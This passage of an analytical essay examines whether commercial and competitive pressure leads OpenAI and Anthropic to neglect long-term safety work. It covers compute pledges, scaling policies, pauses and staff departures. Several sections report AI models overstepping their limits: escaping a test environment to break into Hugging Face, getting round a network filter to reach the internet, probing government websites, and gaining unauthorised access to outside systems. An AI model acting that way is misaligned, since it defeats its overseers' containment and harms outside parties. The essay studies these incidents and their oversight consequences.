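The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and the team's share would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. The company also didn't say how much it would provide each year, so it could have given the team very little until 2027 and still met the pledge.

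Even so, OpenAI seems to have fallen far short of the pledge. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team's computing power had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team ten months after announcing it. Some members continued their research elsewhere in the company.

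This case fits the mismatch claim well, because OpenAI refused a four-year programme chips that products and new models also needed. The company was private, so quarterly reporting can't be the reason. Demand for ChatGPT and the race to train better models are more likely causes, but no public record shows what OpenAI did with those chips. Internal politics may have mattered too. Sutskever had joined the board members who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days.

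### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Under the first versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do, but says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone.

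What Anthropic recommends for all labs differs most from its own plan when it comes to models that could automate AI research. It recommends that any lab with such a model have security roughly at SL4, RAND's second-highest level. In its own plan, it promises security research projects, closer monitoring of its staff and models, and better tests, but it does not promise to reach SL4.

Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

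The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it matches their safety. In April, the company added that it might consider pausing in other cases.

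Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that these cases omit the most likely one, in which a close competitor has weaker safety measures. He also complains that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Nothing in the new policy automatically blocks a release, and Anthropic itself judges whether its safety argument is strong enough. A company that no longer expects to pause may also stop maintaining its ability to do so.

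Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, thinks it still pushes the company to reduce risks. By Mowshowitz's account, Karnofsky also sees an advantage in Risk Reports that can't block a launch, because their writers have less reason to play down what they find. A strict rule may also lead a lab to redefine it when a launch is close. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model under it. This gives Karnofsky's argument some support, but it also supports Mowshowitz's view that outsiders need rules a lab can't easily change.

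The promise to pause also became harder to keep as the necessary safeguards took longer to build. Suppose models can automate AI research by early 2027, as Anthropic thinks plausible, and the security it recommends for them isn't ready until early 2028. A lab that kept the old promise would have to stop for a year and publish four quarterly reports without a new model, which is much harder than accepting a few weeks of delay.

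The rewrite came 12 days after Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round. The timing is weak evidence that investors had the promise removed, though they might well have disliked a promise that could stop the company's main product. Anthropic closed four main rounds between 3 March 2025 and 28 May 2026, and about one day in six during that period fell within 12 days of one of them. AllMind also lists a $5 billion investment by Amazon on 20 April, which raises the share to more than one in five if counted. The money had also arrived before the policy changed, though investors could have known about the change in advance.

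The timing doesn't support Anthropic's explanation either. The company said the situation it feared had not arisen, so it could have waited. The causes it cites, a race between labs and harm to society as a whole, would remain even if every investor were patient. Dated drafts of the policy and records of what investors asked would be much better evidence than the order of the two events.

### A roadmap in place of the promise

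Anthropic's new policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The company says these are not hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. It hopes that publishing the goals will secure staff and money for work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Here Anthropic comes close to admitting that the mismatch exists inside the company. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

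The table leaves out the security goals.

| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on rules for keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no new goal set afterwards |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Listed as met on 8 July |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with some parts incomplete |
| Internal method for finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
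| Automated investigation of cyberattacks | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Proposal on outside evaluators who work inside labs | 15 December 2026 | New goal |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New goal |

The jailbreak goal is the best example of a promise kept. Anthropic met it early, despite having only moderate confidence of success at the start. The work probably also has commercial value, because a lab that knows which attacks succeed can make its filters more precise, and customers dislike filters that block harmless questions. In September, Anthropic advertised new models that would interrupt 85% fewer medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

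The goal for Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its model to have, went less well. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document. It did so, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely, which seems reasonable. In July the company had also relaxed its deadline for updating the public version. The deadline was originally 90 days after any relevant internal update, but the 90 days now begin only when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the updated document.

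When Anthropic retired this goal, it said it needed more time to think about which goals would be most effective for alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. Retiring it left the roadmap with no dated alignment goal from 19 October.

The roadmap's most distant target was about 16 months away in February and eight and a half months away by October. A roadmap like this can help a company keep engineers on a safety project that takes months when a product team wants them. It helps much less with research that needs five years, unless the company divides that research into dated stages.

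### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Labs have also delayed releases when no pledge required it. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of putting the model on general sale. The programme was meant to let them repair their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

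The restriction was still largely in place about eight weeks later. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). It warned that many other AI companies might have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. On that timeline, defenders could expect a head start of two to four quarters at most.

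Anthropic must have lost some sales by restricting access to its strongest model, but its growth hardly suffered. According to AllMind's figures, its run-rate revenue passed $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, while most customers could not use that model. The restriction may also have helped the company commercially. Anthropic was short of computing power, so it might have struggled to serve a large model to everyone. News that a model was too dangerous for general sale is also good advertising, especially to the large companies and governments that Anthropic wanted as customers.

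These motives make Mythos a weak test of whether Anthropic would give up revenue for safety, because holding back the model may not have cost the company much. They don't show that the safety reason was insincere.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework, and slowed the model's development (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

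OpenAI gave details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI stressed to reporters that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), but it wrote in its own document that the breach and the evidence about Astra had made the work more urgent.

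OpenAI said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It did estimate that its new system for monitoring models used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI promised Superalignment the same percentage in 2023. The computing power for monitoring grows automatically as the company runs more models, without anyone having to request it, but it is used to catch bad behaviour now, while Superalignment was supposed to solve a future problem.

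The pause may also have benefited safety researchers relative to their colleagues. When OpenAI moved its paused work into more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment projects, whereas under the mismatch claim we would expect other work to come first.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. A second break-in could have frightened customers and led to lawsuits shortly before a planned stock market listing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios for *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts lasted. By 2 September, less than four weeks after the warning about Astra, OpenAI was telling customers that the model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

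The September pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. OpenAI permanently stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*).

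OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. It told Condon (2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*) that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI later dated the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October, a total of 11 days.

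ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models kept running, so OpenAI lost research time rather than sales. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. That is plausible, since Google would soon be releasing a model about every 16 days. OpenAI had also begun seeking $30 billion from investors that month. It was a bad time to pause if investors cared most about speed, but they could equally have worried about a company that kept losing control of its models.

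### Anthropic's delayed training run

In August, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. But by November it had decided to delay a model.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining of a new model for more than a month to better protect model weights from theft, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

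Amodei described what is probably the same delay in an essay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

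The likely cost is moderate for a company of Anthropic's size. Suppose the new model would raise revenue by 10%, and the delay postpones its release by six weeks. At the third-quarter revenue rate of about $185 million a day, Anthropic would lose roughly $780 million, or less than 5% of one quarter's revenue. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a rival during the delay and stayed.

The delay could even improve the results for the quarter in which it began. Pretraining requires many chips, and Anthropic could use some of them to serve paying customers until January. Any lost sales would come months later, when the model would otherwise have been ready. A manager who cared only about the first results after the listing would have little reason to object, so quarterly pressure doesn't always favour starting the next model sooner. There is no evidence that Anthropic reasoned this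 way.

Better protection for the model weights also benefits Anthropic directly. The improvements in alignment are stronger evidence that Anthropic cares about people outside the company, though customers also prefer models that do what they ask.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay, after dipping below the offer price the week before, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). That added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. One morning's trading can't show why investors bought. The company had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, and Amodei was also proposing laws that would slow its rivals. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that shareholders always sell when a lab slows down for safety.

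Staff also moved to safety work. 北京商报 reported in September that Anthropic had transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the November essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from improving models' abilities to alignment and safety. Both moves go against the third premise of the mismatch claim, that managers take people away from such work. It is unclear how many of them joined projects that will take years, and making a service more reliable also helps to sell it.

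In the same essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. He proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who thinks labs should stop altogether, called the 14 days plainly inadequate. He supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. In that case, six 14-day waits would add 84 days, less than a calendar quarter.

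### How the delays compare with a quarter

| Delay | Length | Share of a 91-day quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, from announcement to the June expansion | About 56 days | About 62% |
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 15% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 12% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 42 days | At least 46% |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for AI research | 14 days | 15% |
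| The legal wait that Amodei proposes | 60 to 90 days | 66% to 99% |

OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is not included because the company gave no date for resuming it. Its delay could be the longest. The figure for Mythos is a minimum because most organisations still had no access to it after June.

None of the other delays lasted a full quarter, but financial reporting probably didn't set their length. OpenAI publishes no quarterly results, and its two pauses were the shortest. The simpler explanation is that each lab paused for as long as it took to fix a particular problem, such as a gap in a network filter.

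These cases are a poor guide to how labs treat the slowest work. RAND estimates that the most important security measures would take five years, or 20 quarters. OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed models for a few weeks when they knew what to fix and roughly how long it would take. Neither has yet delayed one for research that might take years and might fail, and the February rewrite suggests that Anthropic doesn't intend to do so alone.

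### Pacing and the antitrust suit

By August 2026 the labs had settled on the word "pacing" to mean slowing down without stopping, and leading companies had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing as labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than accepting a fixed delay.

Amodei repeatedly used the word "pace" on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. At the Nasdaq he said, "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and under human control. In a television interview reported by Huamani, he compared AI's progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He said Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90 and spend the rest of the gain on building models properly. By that comparison,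 pacing means accelerating less than the company could, while still going one and a half times as fast as before.

A chief executive takes some risk by making this promise to new shareholders on the first day of trading. But the promise includes no date or test that would show whether the company kept it, and investors had already read similar warnings in the prospectus.

Both labs' leaders argue that limits must cover the whole industry. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with proof of safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI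 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said shared standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind.

The models of competition between labs support this view. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if each company expects its rival to respond when it speeds up. But a lab can also use the argument as an excuse never to slow down, by waiting for every competitor to agree. Agreement looks difficult. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between labs and miss some important abilities. In *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, The Information expected the company to struggle to pace its own technology, let alone persuade every other developer.

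An agreement to slow down might also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

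US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would endanger the public. But the subscribers must show that the labs agreed with each other, because companies may lawfully make the same choice independently. Some of the evidence supports the labs on this point. In August OpenAI paused while Anthropic publicly said it didn't need to, and their later delays differed in cause and length.

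The law therefore treats ways of slowing down very differently. A lab can pause alone without breaking antitrust law, but it may lose customers. Labs that promise each other to pause share the commercial cost but risk paying customers three times any losses the customers prove. Antitrust law generally allows companies to ask the government jointly to impose limits, so Amodei's proposals for legislation are legally safer than OpenAI's suggestion that labs agree on limits themselves.

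The US government may not want to act, though. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. Anthropic has promised to publish a framework for regulating the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explain why it hasn't, but it may already have begun the training run it delayed by then.

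## Departures and what staff said

Labs rarely announce that managers have turned down a safety team's request for chips, although they usually announce a pause in a training run. Former employees may know about such refusals, and since 2024 some have publicly explained why they left. A resignation alone shows little, because people also change jobs for money, family reasons or boredom. Their stated reasons are better evidence, though most of the public statements concern OpenAI.

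### OpenAI's long-term safety staff in 2024

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as joint head of Superalignment, the team OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities (Fortune, 2024). In the same statement, he said his team had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare.

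Leike is a good witness to the shortage because he led the team that needed the chips. His statement is weaker evidence of its cause, since "shiny products" could refer to launch dates, the need for revenue or the race with Google. Later that month he joined Anthropic, where he continued to work on similar problems.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety were left by August 2024. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" while the company turned towards products. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AI risks was appropriate to publish. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing safe systems.

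Kokotajlo quit in April, before Leike and most of the others he named, so he didn't see most of these departures from inside the company. He told Goldman that he couldn't speak for everyone's motives, but he guessed that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and wasn't ready for it. That worry is about danger, and it would remain even if the company had no deadlines.

At least one person on his list publicly gave a different reason for leaving. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment. He said that OpenAI's leaders were committed to alignment research and that he had not left because of a lack of support for it. He may have said this out of politeness to old colleagues, but counting his departure as a protest contradicts his own account.

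Other departures had ordinary explanations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was on the Superalignment team during a two-year leave, which was due to end that summer anyway (Aaronson, in *Openness on OpenAI*). Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 because he expected to have more impact at a nonprofit, with more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI offered to support the work. Obsolete's *End of an Era* suggests that the timing may have been related to the company's plans to restructure as a for-profit, but Brundage didn't say so in the announcement it quotes.

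### Who got computing power at OpenAI

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that, according to ten current and former employees, OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times also ran the article, under the title *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that in recent months executives had often refused requests from researchers outside language models, or had granted too little to test an idea properly. Staff working on image and video models also felt neglected.

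Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and that the company had hundreds of projects on questions beyond any single product.

Both sides could be right. Suppose a lab gives 60% of its computing power to long-term research, with 50 points going to language models and 10 to everything else. If executives move eight of those ten points to long-term work on language models, the total is still 60%, but researchers in other fields have lost four fifths of their computing power. In his reply, Chen also counts work towards an automated AI researcher as long-term, and that work would make OpenAI's models more capable.

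The story named three people who left over the change in strategy, and only one of them worked on safety.

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, worked on capabilities. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned earlier. People close to him said the company's leaders rejected his requests for more staff and computing power. He left in January after seven years to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

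Tworek's case may be a better test of short-termism than most cases involving safety research, because the externality explanation hardly applies. A model that kept learning would be very valuable to OpenAI itself, so a patient company would want the research if it was likely to work. But people familiar with the dispute said that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought existing language models more promising. Executives may therefore have refused the project chips because they expected it to fail, which wouldn't be short-sighted.

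Andrea Vallone led research on how OpenAI's models should behave. Two people familiar with her exit said the company had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She did not comment. She joined Anthropic in January. Her safety research was not the slow kind, because it concerned a product that hundreds of millions of people were already using.

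Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025. He suggested that the company was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted it. His complaint is about independence, and would be just as serious if the company were under no time pressure.

The story is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI divided its computing power, but it offers little direct evidence about safety research that takes a long time. Interpretability researchers mostly study language models, so they may have fared better than people working on video.

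One former employee described a cut-throat race in which companies "want to have the best model every quarter". "Quarter" here refers to the pace of competition between labs, since OpenAI published no quarterly results. The reporters add that OpenAI has to convince investors it will earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, thinks that having the best model is the wrong thing to worry about, because OpenAI's advantage is its huge number of users. If most investors agreed with her, they would have little reason to press for faster model releases, and competition from rivals would better explain the hurry.

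### Protests in 2026

In the same month, Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and of several connected crises in the world, of which AI was only one. The phrase could refer to launch schedules or to many other pressures, and Sharma planned to study poetry rather than join a lab that moved more slowly. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, had a more specific complaint about how the company makes money, objecting to advertising in ChatGPT when people had confided so much in it.

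Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

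Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. His colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. This is almost exactly the competition explanation, and it doesn't require pressure from investors. His quoted complaints are about rivals, which is more telling because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time.

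Coxon told Axios that he quit two months before his equity would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), so leaving probably cost him money. That makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to reporters, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, responded publicly. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. According to Huamani, Amodei later answered Coxon with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and for independent evaluators inside the labs.

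Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger, yet one stayed and the other left the industry. Departures are therefore a poor measure of how worried a lab's staff are. A lab's safety researchers might all stay because they are content, or because they are frightened and think they can do more good inside.

### OpenAI's safety staff from July to October 2026

Johannes Heidecke, who had defended OpenAI's shorter testing times in 2025, left as head of safety systems in July. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company was merging its safety and research teams under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also links his exit to the merger.

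Holmstrom and Milgrom advise putting easily measured tasks in separate jobs. This gives some reason to worry about the merger, because the new executive is responsible for both a model's abilities and its safety. But the merger could also give safety researchers earlier access to new models and a more powerful manager to argue for the chips they need.

Two more people left in the same month. Joshua Achiam was OpenAI's chief futurist and had led its work on keeping to its mission. Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, left after less than a year without a public announcement and declined to comment. According to a person familiar with her role, cited in the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement. OpenAI responded that ethics there doesn't belong to one person or team. Bakalar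 had commented on the pace of work at a conference, saying "we're constantly building the plane while flying it", but she didn't give that as her reason for leaving.

David Robinson's complaint came closest to the mismatch claim. He left OpenAI in late September after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October he published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A week later he told Simon (2026) that the "culture is broken" at the company, as reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

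Robinson objects to OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, finding the problems and then improving the safeguards. In the passages translated in 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), he says this method is bound to fail from time to time, and that the failures grow as the systems become more powerful. He wanted labs to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. Such protection takes slow and careful planning, and he says his colleagues were too busy sprinting to consider changes that large. He had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

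In Robinson's account, product deadlines displaced slow work, and he was in a good position to see it. But his job may also have made the problem look worse than it was elsewhere in the company. Twelve reports in three and a half years averages one every three and a half months, each due by a launch. A researcher on a three-year project might have felt much less rushed. Robinson blamed the industry's culture more than its investors, and he didn't think new rules and laws would be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

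Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni believed they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of "the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

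OpenAI didn't say what the information was. Achiam, by then outside the company, argued that people couldn't judge whether such a damaging step was justified without knowing this. Even if Balesni was right, a company that wants to control what an outside investigator hears is protecting its reputation or avoiding legal trouble, which is different from taking people off a long project to meet a launch date.

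### The reasons side by side

The table leaves out the three researchers who were dismissed, because they didn't choose to leave. It also leaves out Achiam, because his published comments are about the dismissals rather than his own departure.

| Person | Lab and date of exit | Work | What the person blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance | Commercial focus, and danger |
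| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Long-term safety | Priority for products |
| Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Alignment | Nothing (wanted a new focus) |
| Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Policy | Limits on independence and publishing |
| Cunningham | OpenAI, 2025 | Economics | Research that promoted the company |
| Tworek | OpenAI, January 2026 | Capabilities | Difficulty of doing other kinds of research |
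| Vallone | OpenAI, by January 2026 | User safety | Nothing in public |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety | Unspecified pressures |
| Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Research | Advertising revenue |
| Heidecke | OpenAI, July 2026 | Head of safety | Nothing (reports cite the merger) |
| Bakalar | OpenAI, July 2026 | Ethics | Nothing in public |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Capabilities | Competition, and danger |
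| Robinson | OpenAI, September 2026 | Safety reports | Launch deadlines, and danger |

Only Robinson clearly blamed deadlines. Kokotajlo, Leike and Hitzig blamed commercial aims, which can hurt safety work even without a deadline. None of the 13 blamed quarterly results or a funding round in the words reporters quoted. That is to be expected because they left private companies, so it can't show how staff at a listed lab will feel after a few years of earnings calls.

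The categories also overlap, because a lab may set a launch date in response to a rival.

### What insiders can and can't see

Staff can see that a request was refused or that a colleague moved to another team, but they usually can't see why an executive made the decision. Leike could report that his team was short of chips, but only OpenAI's leaders know whether they were thinking about investors, competition from Google or doubts about the research. Staff testimony is therefore much better evidence that managers move resources away from slow safety work than of why they do it.

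People who speak out are not a random sample of those who leave. Suppose 100 safety researchers quit, ten of them because of deadlines. If all ten say so publicly and only nine of the other 90 give a reason, ten of the 19 public statements will be about deadlines. Journalists add to this bias because they are less likely to cover someone who left for an ordinary reason, such as a shorter commute.

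Staff silence can make conditions at a lab look better than they are. *Vox* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI soon dropped the practice, but nobody knows how many people had kept quiet until then. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 fear that the affair has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If they are right, staff will make fewer statements in future even if conditions get worse.

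People also leave for money. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and a person might accept one whether or not their lab was short-termist. Employees who can sell valuable shares can also afford to retire or to resign on principle. After Robinson's essay, some readers demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company on principle disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Disclosure would help readers judge a former employee's statement, but someone's wealth doesn't make their account of a problem such as a chip shortage false.

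Share sales will make departures from Anthropic especially hard to interpret, as they did with the inventors who left newly listed companies in Bernstein's study. Staff usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. If safety researchers leave Anthropic in 2027, the timing alone won't show whether they left because of the pressure of quarterly results or because they had much more money.

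Burnout is harder to separate from the claim because deadlines may cause it. Someone worn out by a dozen launches may say only that they need a rest, and sorting departures by stated reason will put them under "nothing".

Leike, Schulman and Vallone all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The two labs released models at a similar pace in 2025, so a slower release schedule is unlikely to explain the moves. More likely, they expected better support for their work or trusted Anthropic's management more. Their moves suggest that a lab under much the same competitive pressure can still be more attractive to safety researchers. Anthropic also gained some of what OpenAI lost, so adding up exits at each lab would overstate how much research was lost overall. OpenAI still has to secure its own models with its remaining staff.

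### What a proper count would need

Kokotajlo's estimate implies that OpenAI lost about 14 of 30 people, or 47%, in the first eight months of 2024. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that about 67% of OpenAI's staff were still there two years after joining. If people leave at a steady rate, a group of 30 would normally lose about four in eight months. The difference is too large to be chance, but members of a team don't decide independently whether to leave, especially when both of its leaders have just quit. Kokotajlo's figure is also a single estimate by a former employee with strong views.

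A better analysis would compare the departure rates of safety researchers and capability researchers of similar seniority at the same lab over the same months. If the rates were the same, a company-wide cause, such as a rise in the share price or an attempt to remove the chief executive, would explain the departures better than neglect of safety would. The count would also have to include new hires and people who changed teams. A lab that lost 14 safety researchers and hired 20 would have a larger safety team, though it might have lost its most experienced members.

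Even an accurate count of departures would miss people who stay at the lab but drop a slow project for a quick one. Only a survey of current staff could find them. It would have to be anonymous, run by an outsider, and ask everyone the same question at fixed intervals. For instance, it could ask whether in the past month they had put aside work with more than a year left to run, and for what. If the share who said yes rose before launches but not before the end of a quarter, that would be far better evidence about deadlines than a resignation letter.

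## Ownership and board structures

A lab's managers decide which projects stay staffed, but owners and directors can replace the managers, and investors can attach conditions to their money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI divide these powers differently, so the people who can speed up work or allow more time for it differ from lab to lab.

### Investors' deadlines at OpenAI

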